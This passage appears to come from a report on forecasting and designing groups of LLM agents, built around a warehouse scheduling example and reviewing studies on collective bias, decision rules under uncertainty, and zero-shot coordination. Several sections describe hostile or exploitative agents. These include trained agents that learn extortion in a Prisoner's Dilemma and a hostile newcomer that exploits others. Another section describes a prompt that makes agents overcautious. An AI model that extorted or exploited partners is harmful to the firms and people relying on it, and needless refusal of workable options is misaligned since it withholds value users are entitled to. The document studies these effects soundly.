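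In small groups, whichever word got an early lead usually won. As groups grew, the same word won more and more often. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, then 98%, then 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair. This collective bias can differ from the bias of a single agent. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A forecaster therefore needs the whole table of responses and the group size. Even then, there may be no winner to predict, since large groups of Llama agents failed to agree on either word for two of the 11 pairs.

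Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, moved these simulated agents from random meetings onto networks with fixed contacts. The usual winner stayed the same in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, and reversed in the other two. In groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" beat "he" in every run when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had only four contacts. Agreement on these sparse networks took up to 12 times as long. Forecasts of the winner therefore held up on a new network much better than forecasts of how long agreement would take.

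In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found that agents stopped coordinating above a critical group size, which differed between models. In groups of 50, some models coordinated fully in all 20 runs and others in none, so a forecaster would need to know which model the agents used.

### Individual forecasts and group forecasts

A model that predicts individual agents well may still predict the group poorly. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, recorded about 9,600 groups of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. They fitted a model from the physics of magnets, in which each agent has its own leaning and its contacts pull it towards their opinions or push it away from them. Given only the opening opinions, the fitted model predicted later ones on new questions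 better than standard alternatives did. It also worked on types of network it had not been fitted to, and it roughly reproduced how often groups kept, lost or reversed their initial majority.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these records with simpler predictors. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved the prediction of its next opinion in all 16 combinations of model, type of question and test conditions. It also improved the point estimate for the group's average opinion in 14 of them, but the gain was statistically clear in only six. The table shows the results for Llama agents discussing new political statements on new networks, a combination Itkin picked out because the two measures conflict so plainly. Lower numbers are better.

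| What the predictor uses | Error for an agent's next opinion (log loss) | Error for the group's average opinion (scale −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, plus the group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The same, plus neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

To forecast a whole discussion, a predictor has to use its own predictions for one round as input for the next. Small errors can then push the simulated group into states that the real group never enters. This risk is greater for a predictor that relies heavily on other agents' opinions.

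In a further test on 24 new statements, Itkin fixed the predictors and the comparisons before collecting any responses. Past opinions had earlier improved forecasts for Qwen agents and worsened them for Gemma agents, but this pattern did not reappear in forecasts made from the start. After three rounds of observation, past opinions did improve forecasts for Qwen agents. However, a much simpler method had about a tenth of the squared error of a network model adjusted to the same three rounds. The simpler method used only two rates: how often an agent that agreed in one round agreed in the next, and how often an agent that disagreed switched to agreeing.

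A simulation can also match the group's behaviour while getting individuals wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares LLM agents with people in repeated social dilemmas on networks. The agents reproduced the overall course of human cooperation, but they differed less from one another than people do and didn't respond to their neighbours' cooperation the way people do. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will get anything else right.

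### Why the findings differ

This is partly because the researchers were predicting different things. The exact course of a committee's discussion is much harder to forecast than its choice among three options, because many discussions lead to the same choice. Small changes in the discussion can change the choice mainly when the committee is nearly undecided.

However, averages over many agents can't always be forecast. The songs' shares varied even with 720 agents per world, while the naming game became certain in large groups, probably because early accidents spread differently in the two experiments. In the naming game, many pairs meet during each round and every agent forgets all but its last five encounters, so chance events in different parts of a large group tend to cancel out. In the song experiment, the agents act one at a time and all see the same total, which includes every early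 recommendation, so adding agents at the end of the queue doesn't average out what the first 30 did. This comparison suggests that a shared calendar showing how many firms want each bay slot would make the warehouse harder to forecast than private dealings between pairs of firms.

The successful forecasts also depended on unusual access to the agents. A table of 1,365 memories is manageable, but no table could cover every set of 15 written arguments that a committee member might read. Baumann and Starnini expect their formula to fail for agents with memory, whose decisions depend on one another. They suggest adding detail to the measured response step by step until forecast and simulation agree. Someone would still have to question the agents, and the warehouse operator cannot question a supplier's agent without the supplier's permission.

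Forecasting an outcome can also depend on knowing the exact starting point. Anyone who had the software and the final wording of the question could predict the deterministic committees' answers exactly by running a copy. A designer usually knows what kind of case will come up but not how someone will phrase it.

### A test for predictability

A few dozen runs can show which quantities in a particular system are worth forecasting. Suppose the nine firms lend copies of their twelve agents to the warehouse operator for a trial of a typical Monday. Before the first run, the operator writes down each quantity of interest, the period it covers and the acceptable error, for example the number of lorries unloaded by noon, give or take three. Choosing these afterwards would make it too easy to find something that looks predictable.

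The operator first runs the same Monday 20 times without changing anything. With commercial models, the results normally vary somewhat. If all 20 runs match, the operator has learned only that the software produces the same result each time, as the deterministic committees did.

The next step is to run 20 versions of the Monday with differences that will occur in practice but ought not to matter, such as a reworded delivery request, two messages in reverse order, or a lorry that arrives a minute later. If the results spread much more widely than in the plain reruns, the outcome is sensitive to its starting point. Plotting the spread hour by hour shows how far ahead a forecast can reach. It also helps to repeat the trial with the messages between agents switched off. If the spread remains, it comes from the individual agents, and if it shrinks, their interaction was increasing it.

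The operator then looks for a predictor and tests it on runs that were not used to build it. Those runs should be whole mornings, because different hours of the same morning are too similar. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, show why this test is necessary. They modelled groups of three agents that discussed medical diagnoses, assuming that a fixed hidden belief keeps pulling each agent's opinion back. Their measure of fit, R², is 1 when the model predicts changes in opinion perfectly, 0 when it does no better than predicting the average change, and negative when it does worse.

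| Model behind the agents | R² on the runs used for fitting | R² on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 |

All three fits look good in the first column, but only the Llama fit was much use on new runs. Any elaborate predictor should also be compared with very simple ones, such as "the same as last Monday" or the average of all Mondays. Forecasts made at dawn should be scored separately from those made at nine o'clock, when the operator has already watched the first hours.

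Each quantity goes into one of three groups. The operator can predict it if some method, however simple, stays within the acceptable error on new mornings and still does so after the small changes. If single runs differ too much for that but separate batches of runs give about the same spread, the operator can give a range with rough odds, as with the cost of a single run in the Beer Game. The operator should treat the quantity as unknown if the batches disagree, if the agents are not available for trials, or if the forecast has to cover conditions that no run included. The figures below are invented.

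| Quantity | 20 identical runs | 20 runs with small changes | Further evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries unloaded by noon | 57 to 60 | 56 to 61 | Average of past Mondays is right to within 3 on new ones | Predict |
| Longest wait at the gate | 15 to 50 minutes | 15 to 70 minutes | A second batch gives 15 to 65 minutes | Give a range |
| Supplier with the most early slots | Supplier A in 18 runs | Supplier A in 8 runs | Supplier D leads in 11 runs of a second batch | Treat as unknown |
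| Longest wait after a firm changes its agent's model | No runs possible | No runs possible | The new agent does not exist yet | Treat as unknown |

The third row has a fragility of 0.10 in the identical runs and 0.60 in the changed ones, so reruns alone would have badly misled the operator. Ranges can also mislead, because an event that happens on one morning in fifty will be missing from 20 runs about two times in three. The worst wait in the table is therefore not the worst that can occur. The operator has to repeat the sorting whenever the system changes, even if the calendar just starts to display something new.

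### Narrowing the system or accepting surprise

If an important quantity turns out to be unknown, the designer can restrict the system until a forecast becomes possible. Several of the experiments suggest how. When Shimao and colleagues let committee members read only the last three arguments instead of 15, the discussions diverged more slowly in all four scenarios they tested. Hiding the recommendation counts made the song choices repeatable. On a network where every agent has the same number of contacts, the averaging error that Baumann and Starnini describe disappears, and a forecaster needs far fewer measurements.

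These restrictions make the agents less useful. A scheduling agent that remembers only three messages cannot hold a partner to last week's promise, and agents that never hear from one another cannot correct one another. In the mathematics discussions that El and colleagues recorded, groups whose initial majority was wrong switched to the right answer more often than correct majorities were lost. Cutting off communication would have prevented both the corrections and the losses. Using one model for every agent simplifies forecasting but makes it more likely that they will all make the same mistake. A predictable outcome may also be bad, as when a large group settles on the same biased word every time. The measurements also cost money.

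Accepting surprise keeps the agents flexible, but it requires spare stock, empty bay slots, and people who watch the system and can step in. It also means occasional losses that nobody had planned for. The warehouse operator has to accept some surprise, because no single firm can simplify the agents of the other eight. Accepting surprise is tolerable where mistakes are small and easy to undo, such as an unfair distribution of early slots on one Monday, but much less tolerable for a cold room full of medicines.

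In the most serious cases, the operator may be able to restrict an outcome without restricting the agents' behaviour. If the booking system refuses any pallet beyond the cold room's capacity, and the staff admit only booked pallets, the room cannot overflow, whatever the twelve agents do. The operator still cannot tell who will get the space or how many firms the system will turn away, so those outcomes need their own forecast or reserve.

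## Choosing a standard of success without reliable probabilities

The warehouse operator has to choose a design even if the result depends on events whose odds nobody knows. Suppose it is considering three designs. Under design A, all twelve agents run on the same model and trade bay slots freely, and the operator keeps no slots in reserve. Under design B, the firms use several different models and the operator reserves some slots for emergencies. Under design C, each firm has fixed slots that its agents cannot trade.

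The operator considers four scenarios for the coming year. In the first, the agents behave as forecast. In the second, the mix of partners shifts as firms replace their agents. In the third, a correlated failure, many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. In the fourth, a hostile newcomer joins the network and exploits the agents already there. The invented scores below are the nine firms' total saving for the year, in thousands of pounds, compared with running the warehouses without agents.

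| Design | As forecast | Partner mix shifts | Correlated failure | Hostile newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 20 | −40 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

### Four decision rules

Expected value is the average score, with each scenario weighted by its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the scenarios probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, in the order of the table. Design A's expected value is 0.70 × 100 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × (−40) = 88.8. B's is 76.2 and C's is 49.9, so A is the best choice by this standard.

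Maximin uses no probabilities and picks the design whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are −40 for A, 20 for B and 45 for C, so it picks C.

Minimax regret also requires no probabilities. A design's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score that any listed design achieves there. If the hostile newcomer arrives, A scores −40 and C scores 45, the best of the listed designs, so the regret of having chosen A is 45 − (−40) = 85. Under this rule, the operator chooses the design whose largest regret is smallest, which is B.

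| Design | As forecast | Partner mix shifts | Correlated failure | Hostile newcomer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 40 | 85 | 85 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

Satisficing means aiming for a result that is good enough, which here means picking the design that meets a threshold in the most scenarios. With a threshold of 60, that is B, which meets it in three scenarios, while A meets it in two and C in none. With a threshold of 40 it is C, which meets it in all four, and with a threshold of 80 it is A. Because the choice depends on the threshold, the threshold should come from outside the table, for instance from the saving below which firms would leave the network.

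The rules disagree because the designs have different weaknesses, and sometimes a designer can choose between them without estimating any probability precisely. Suppose the only possible scenarios are the forecast and the hostile newcomer, which has probability p. A's expected value is 100 − 140p and B's is 80 − 60p, so B overtakes A when p exceeds 25%, and C overtakes B at about 55%. To choose between A and B, the operator only has to judge whether p could be as high as 25%. If everyone involved thinks it is far lower, A is the better choice on average, provided the firms could survive a year at −40.

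If a designer always makes a best guess at the probabilities and maximises expected value, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy, the chosen policy may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes this as the main worry about Broome's advice. The 2% for a hostile newcomer is a guess about agents that may not exist yet. Basing it on two hundred quiet mornings with the present agents would be what *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls wishful extrapolation, the use of untenable assumptions to extend a finding to new conditions.

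### Robust decision making

The methods so far choose from a fixed list of designs, using a fixed list of scenarios. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND around 2000, is mostly about improving those lists. RAND calls the traditional approach "predict-then-act", because analysts first predict what will happen and then look for the best response. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim of his method as better decisions instead of better predictions.

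The people affected start by agreeing on goals, candidate designs, and a list of things they are unsure about. Analysts then simulate each design under hundreds or thousands of different combinations of assumptions and search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. In the warehouse network, they might find that design B mostly fails when more than eight agents share a model and fewer than one bay slot in twenty is free. The operator can then address that weakness, perhaps by limiting how many agents may use the same model, and the analysts simulate the revised design again. Finally, the analysts look for combinations of assumptions they had left out that would overturn the conclusion.

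In an early application, which Mogensen and Thorstad summarise, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, and the two combined. Their simulated economy contained many producers who chose technologies and affected one another's later choices. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger set, and the researchers measured each policy's regret while varying the five assumptions that mattered most. They then drew a map whose axes were the probability of high climate damage and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and falling costs. The combined policy was better wherever both probabilities were moderate or large. Like the 25% line above, the map can help people who disagree about the odds, since they can often agree on which side of the line the odds fall.

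Some versions of the approach start from a single plan. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply in which the plan was to leave the reservoirs as they were, and success meant at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. The analysts worked backwards to find the changes in temperature and rainfall at which the reservoirs would no longer meet that standard. This left two scenarios, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists only had to judge how likely the climate was to become too dry. But this division puts a slight shortage in the same category as a disastrous one, and it may be of little use for judging a different plan.

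For groups of LLM agents, the simulation is the difficult part. A water model rests on well-understood physics, but nobody has a comparable model of how twelve agents from nine firms will respond to one another. Replacing the agents with simple formulas would make thousands of runs practical but might leave out the behaviour that causes trouble. Using the real agents takes a lot of computation, as it did for Baumann and Starnini even with one simple agent. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, emphasises using several models instead of one, which seems right here. Designers could run many simple simulations built on different assumptions about how agents adapt, then use the real agents to check the cases where designs fail.

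### Plans with signposts

A design can change during the year. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what quantity to monitor (the signpost), and what to change if that quantity crosses a set value (the trigger). In Robalino and Lempert's study, the subsidy ended once the new technology captured a set share of the market, or if it had not reached a lower share after a certain number of years.

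An operator could start with design A and switch to C at the first sign of a hostile newcomer. If losses build up evenly over the year and the switch comes after 13 weeks, the year's score is a quarter of −40 plus three-quarters of 45, or about 24, slightly better than B's 20. If the newcomer goes unnoticed for more than about 15 weeks, B would have been better. False alarms also lower the score, but an ordinary year with ten unnecessary weeks under C would still score about 90, compared with 80 for B.

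This plan therefore beats B in three of the four scenarios if the signpost responds quickly enough. It does not help against a correlated failure that does all its damage in one morning, because no warning signs appear beforehand. The operator needs protection already in place for that kind of failure, such as B's mix of models and spare slots. The nine firms also have to agree on the trigger in advance, since those that profit most from trading slots will have reasons to call any warning a false alarm.

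Vague triggers make such disputes worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which is about national strategy, recommends concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. "Three firms report orders that their agents did not place" would be a usable trigger for the warehouses, while "signs of hostile behaviour" would not. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an automatic version, a rule that reduces an AI system's authority to decide when evidence about its behaviour worsens and restores it when the evidence improves. The rule intervened more often when the simulated AI deteriorated, as intended. It relies on calculated probabilities, however, so it shows how a trigger can work but not how to set one when the probabilities are unknown. (Releasing a system in stages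 applies the same idea to deployment.)

### Objections and replies

Critics say worst-case rules are too cautious. An operator who chooses C over B gives up 30 if the year goes as forecast and gains 25 only if a hostile newcomer appears. Maximin would still favor C if C's other three scores fell to 46, because it compares only the worst outcomes. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative" and argues for minimax regret, because a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best available in every scenario.

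Minimax regret is a good standard for decisions such as allocating bay slots. For a cold room full of medicines, the operator may reasonably prefer maximin, accepting a lower saving to get the best guarantee against spoilage.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that its choice can depend on designs that nobody adopts. Suppose a consultant proposes design D, under which staff vet every outside agent in person. D is slow and expensive, so it scores only 20 in the first three scenarios. In the scenario with a hostile newcomer, it scores 80, because the newcomer attacks rival warehouses instead and their customers move to this one. This raises the best score in that scenario from 45 to 80, and B's largest regret from 25 to 60. C's largest regret is still 50 and D's is 80, so minimax regret now picks C, although nothing about B or C has changed.

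Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to the spoiler effect in elections, where a new candidate who loses still changes the winner. They consider it serious because the list of options is partly arbitrary, since a planner can always divide one policy into several variants. Their remedy is satisficing with a fixed threshold. This works like approval voting, where voters approve every acceptable candidate, so a new candidate takes no votes from the others. With a threshold of 60, B still passes in three scenarios and still wins after D is added. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give the spoiler effect more weight and add that an outcome is still catastrophic even if no available option would have prevented it.

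A fixed threshold is still open to a further objection, that the choice of scenarios hides probabilities. Counting the scenarios in which a design passes treats each as equally important, much as if they were equally likely. Suppose the operator splits the hostile newcomer scenario into four, in which the newcomer poses as a retailer, a supplier, a haulier or a maintenance firm. With a threshold of 60, D now passes in four of the seven scenarios and B in three, so D wins because of how the operator divided the scenarios.

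Some analysts count the plausible probability assignments under which a design does well enough on average, instead of counting scenarios. The objection applies again if the weights on those assignments are probabilities. Someone who is half confident that the chance of a newcomer is 10% and half confident that it is 30% in effect estimates the chance at 20%, and could use expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the weights are probabilities only if one of the assignments is correct, and that the evidence may be too thin for any of them to be correct. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and they find the objection harder to answer when analysts count scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true.

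A designer can avoid the problem when the choice does not depend on the weights. If the options are A, B and C and the threshold is 60, B passes in every scenario where A passes and also in the correlated failure, while C never passes, so no weighting of the four scenarios can put A or C ahead of B. If splitting or merging scenarios changes the winner, as it does once D is added, the designer has to defend the weights openly.

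Deciding which scenarios to list also takes judgement. Without the hostile newcomer, C is worse than B in every remaining scenario, so there would be no reason to consider it. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, observe that decision theory offers no guidance on this choice and treats every scenario as either fully possible or impossible. They propose giving each scenario a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, so a designer can take one scenario more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

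For minimax regret, the designer multiplies each regret by the scenario's degree of membership. With a degree of 0.2 for the hostile newcomer and 1 for the others, the largest regrets are 40 for A, 20 for B and 50 for C. B wins at any degree from 0 to 1, so the firms don't have to agree on how seriously to take the newcomer. Dominitz and Manski show that minimax regret and expected value, weighted in this way, always pass three tests. One is that raising a scenario's degree should never turn the choice away from a design that is best in that scenario. Weighted maximin often fails at least one of the tests. A small weight makes a regret matter less, but it turns a good score into a low one, so maximin may focus on a scenario precisely because it is far-fetched.

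Dominitz and Manski also allow for a scenario that nobody has described. They suggest setting limits on how well or badly each option could turn out in that scenario, instead of giving the scenario a probability. The cap on cold-room bookings is one such limit.

For the warehouse network, these arguments favour using expected value for quantities whose probabilities have held up in repeated trials. For the rest, the operator could first reject any design that falls below a fixed floor in any scenario, then choose the remaining design that meets a higher threshold in the most scenarios. With a floor of zero and a threshold of 60, the operator would reject A and choose B. The operator could still use regret to see what that choice gives up.

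### Experience with AI agents

Robust decision making and signposts come mainly from climate, water and energy planning. In AI, they appear mostly as recommendations for governments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), for example, recommends using both to decide which emergency capabilities to build, and favours those that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a similar approach, using simulations to keep AI governance organisations from being caught by surprise. There still seems to be no worked application to a group of LLM agents.

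Maximin and minimax regret have a longer history with artificial agents. *Regret-Based Multi-Agent Coordination with Uncertain Task Rewards* (2013) used minimax regret to coordinate agents when the value of their tasks is uncertain, with emergency responders as one application. More recently, researchers have used both rules to train agents for partners they have never encountered, treating each possible partner as a scenario.

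In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents to play three rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The training partners followed nine strategies, including constant cooperation and constant defection. The table gives results with 512 new partners that each behaved much like one of the nine training partners.

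| Rule used in training | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Best average over the nine strategies | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

Each worst-case rule did best on its own measure, and maximin also had the highest average. But the maximin agent mostly defected. Its training had concentrated on the worst partner, one that always defects, so it never learned to respond to cooperation. Two copies of an agent that always defects each earn 3 over the three rounds when they could have earned 12. That is a regret of 9, which matches the figure in the table. So in a social dilemma, maximin can produce agents that are safe with any partner but unable to cooperate even with each other.

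The results were different in a cooking game, where two agents deliver soup together. With new partners, maximin averaged about 196 points, minimax regret 172, and training on an even mix of partners 151. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of regret were too rough. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible result with each partner, and finding that result takes a lot of extra training.

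In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher form of worst-case training, in which a second program repeatedly generates partners that make the agent score as low as possible. This training was the best method in a kitchen task where each cook could work alone, but the worst of the existing methods they tested in two tasks where success almost always requires coordination. Their own method generates partners that maximise the agent's regret, but rewards those partners for being able to do well with at least one teammate. It had the highest average score in five of six tasks.

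These experiments suggest that the effect of a worst-case rule on cooperation depends on which partners it includes. Villin and colleagues chose cooking partners that were diverse but cooperative, so preparing for the worst of them still meant learning to work together. If the partners include a constant defector or a saboteur, an agent trained under the same rule learns not to expect cooperation from anyone. A designer who wants to preserve cooperation might therefore train or select agents against the worst partner that is still capable of cooperating, and deal with hostile partners by limiting what any agent can do. The evidence comes from small agents that learned simple games by trial and error, so it may not apply to LLM agents.

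There is also little evidence that any of these rules leads to better decisions in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the effects of long-term policies take decades to appear, and that existing studies of robust decision making look at how people use and perceive its tools. A warehouse network produces results within weeks, so designers could test the rules. One team could choose a design by expected value and another by robust decision making, and a third could expose both designs to disruptions that neither of the first two had seen.

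## Preparing agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners

The twelve agents will have to meet whichever standard the warehouse operator adopts while working with unfamiliar partners, because any firm can replace its agent overnight. Agents that work well with their training partners often fail to do so with new ones.

When agents fail to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, the usual cause is a private convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, describes a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example. People pick up conventions from a shared world, but agents that train only with each other invent their own and never learn that a stranger would behave differently. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot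 Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving. Each pair settles on left or right by chance, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its value, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, the standard training method, one program controls both players and improves them together. Players trained this way settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1. When one of them is paired with a separately trained partner, which has also settled on one of the nine, the two match only one time in nine, for an average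 of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the best choice with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one that stands out, but players trained by self-play never pick it.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game before every training game, using different labels for each player. A player can't rely on "the third lever" because its partner sees the levers in a different order. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can still identify.

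Other-play was tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. The method shuffles the colours of the cards. Some versions of the agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
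| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column does not show the differences that appear in the second. In one of the worst pairings, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but not all codes. One agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

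Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

In the problem Hu and colleagues called zero-shot coordination, agents meet with no chance to practise together or adjust to each other, but each has been prepared by its designer to work with strangers. The designers may agree beforehand on how to train their agents, but not on what the agents will do. Stone and colleagues had posed an older problem, ad hoc teamwork, in a 2010 paper subtitled *Collaboration without Pre-Coordination*. In ad hoc teamwork, a newcomer, such as a robot joining an existing football team, usually learns its teammates' habits while it plays, and its teammates may not have been prepared for newcomers. The warehouse network combines the harder conditions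 of both problems, because a new scheduling agent must work with the other agents from its first morning, without time to learn their habits, and the other eight firms have promised nothing about how they prepared them.

Later methods have helped but have solved neither problem. Off-belief learning (2021) first trains an agent to take a partner's past moves only at face value, so agents cannot develop codes. *OvercookedV2* (2025) tested several other methods in a cooking game in which some cooks know things that others need to know. Self-play agents learned to signal, for instance by putting an ingredient on the middle counter, but with strangers they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-play improved scores with strangers in most kitchens, but they stayed far below scores with familiar partners.

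### Strangers built on language models

LLM agents learn from much the same text, so they might share enough conventions to avoid this problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or off, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A right guess earns the pair 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also withdraw for a small reward.

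Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 10 − 5 = 5. If Alice signals with the light instead and Bob guesses, their expected payoff is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, where p is the probability that they read the light the same way. Signalling is therefore better only when p is above 75%. If they have not agreed on a code, p is about 50% and signalling earns nothing on average.

Most of the leading models signalled anyway. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither code was better, then chose "on" for cat. Playing Bob, GPT-5.2 described "on" for dog as the natural convention. The models were not consistent about which code was natural. GPT-5.2 made the safe choice of removing the wall in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy, and it then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and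 OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to make the safe choice more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol made it far less often than GPT-5.2.

These agents can also use words to coordinate, which can help or hurt. In one game, agents that wrote their whole strategy as a program in advance almost always matched, because they paired A with 1 and C with 2. In the cat and dog game, many programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

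As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers add the same short text to all their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. With this text, agents consistently removed the wall. Failures became less frequent in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The text had little effect on agents that wrote programs, and it made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played, because they kept taking the safe option. Hayler and colleagues prefer that error to agents confidently acting on conflicting conventions. That is reasonable for a loading yard, but excessive caution would waste much of the value of a long partnership.

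Teams of identical agents also did poorly in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), so unfamiliarity is not the only obstacle to cooperation. On the hardest level, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a coordination score of 17.5%. Models that made good progress on the basic tasks did not necessarily coordinate well.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool of partners

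In all these games the partners want the same thing. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) studies agents that gain by betraying each other. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds per episode, with these payoffs in each round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

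Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so over many rounds it is worthwhile only with a partner that reciprocates.

Each learning agent spent half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learner had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves. Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. The first was advantage actor-critic, a standard form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward). The second trained a network to predict how the game would continue, then favoured moves with good predicted results. With both methods and 10 random seeds (separate runs from different random starting points), the learning agents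 came to cooperate with one another.

Two changes to the training each ended in mutual defection. In the first, the learner received a label at the start of each episode that gave a fixed partner's five probabilities or marked the partner as another learner. In the second, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so that learners met only each other. (For the predictive method they also replaced the games between fixed strategies in its initial training data with random moves, so that comparison changed two things at once.)

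To explain these results, they rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner during the episode and switch to the best reply, without further changes to its network. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation just attractive enough for the partner while keeping the larger share.

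Suppose an extorter cooperates three times in four after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner loses 1 by cooperating but gains an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in the next round, so a partner that looks for the best reply will cooperate every time. The partner then averages 0.5 a round and the extorter 1.25, compared with 1 each if both always cooperated. The extorters that Weis and colleagues trained earned about 0.9 with the predictive method and 1.25 with the other.

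In the last stage, two extorters trained against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating and adapted to the rewards it received, so both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then through training updates to their networks. The two earlier versions failed because their agents did not learn to adapt during an episode, and without that adaptation neither agent can reward the other into cooperating. Agents with labels did not need to infer anything from their partner's behaviour, and agents that met only other learners had little reason to learn how.

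The result is encouraging because it requires no special method for modelling how partners learn, but its scope is narrow. It covers one game with two moves, and networks with only 128 internal units. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because they considered that long enough for such small networks to treat the game as endless. A more capable agent might count the rounds and defect near the end, which would give its partner a reason to defect earlier. With the actor-critic method, some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation and later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The cooperating learners had also trained in the same pool, so they were more familiar with each other than two firms' agents would be.

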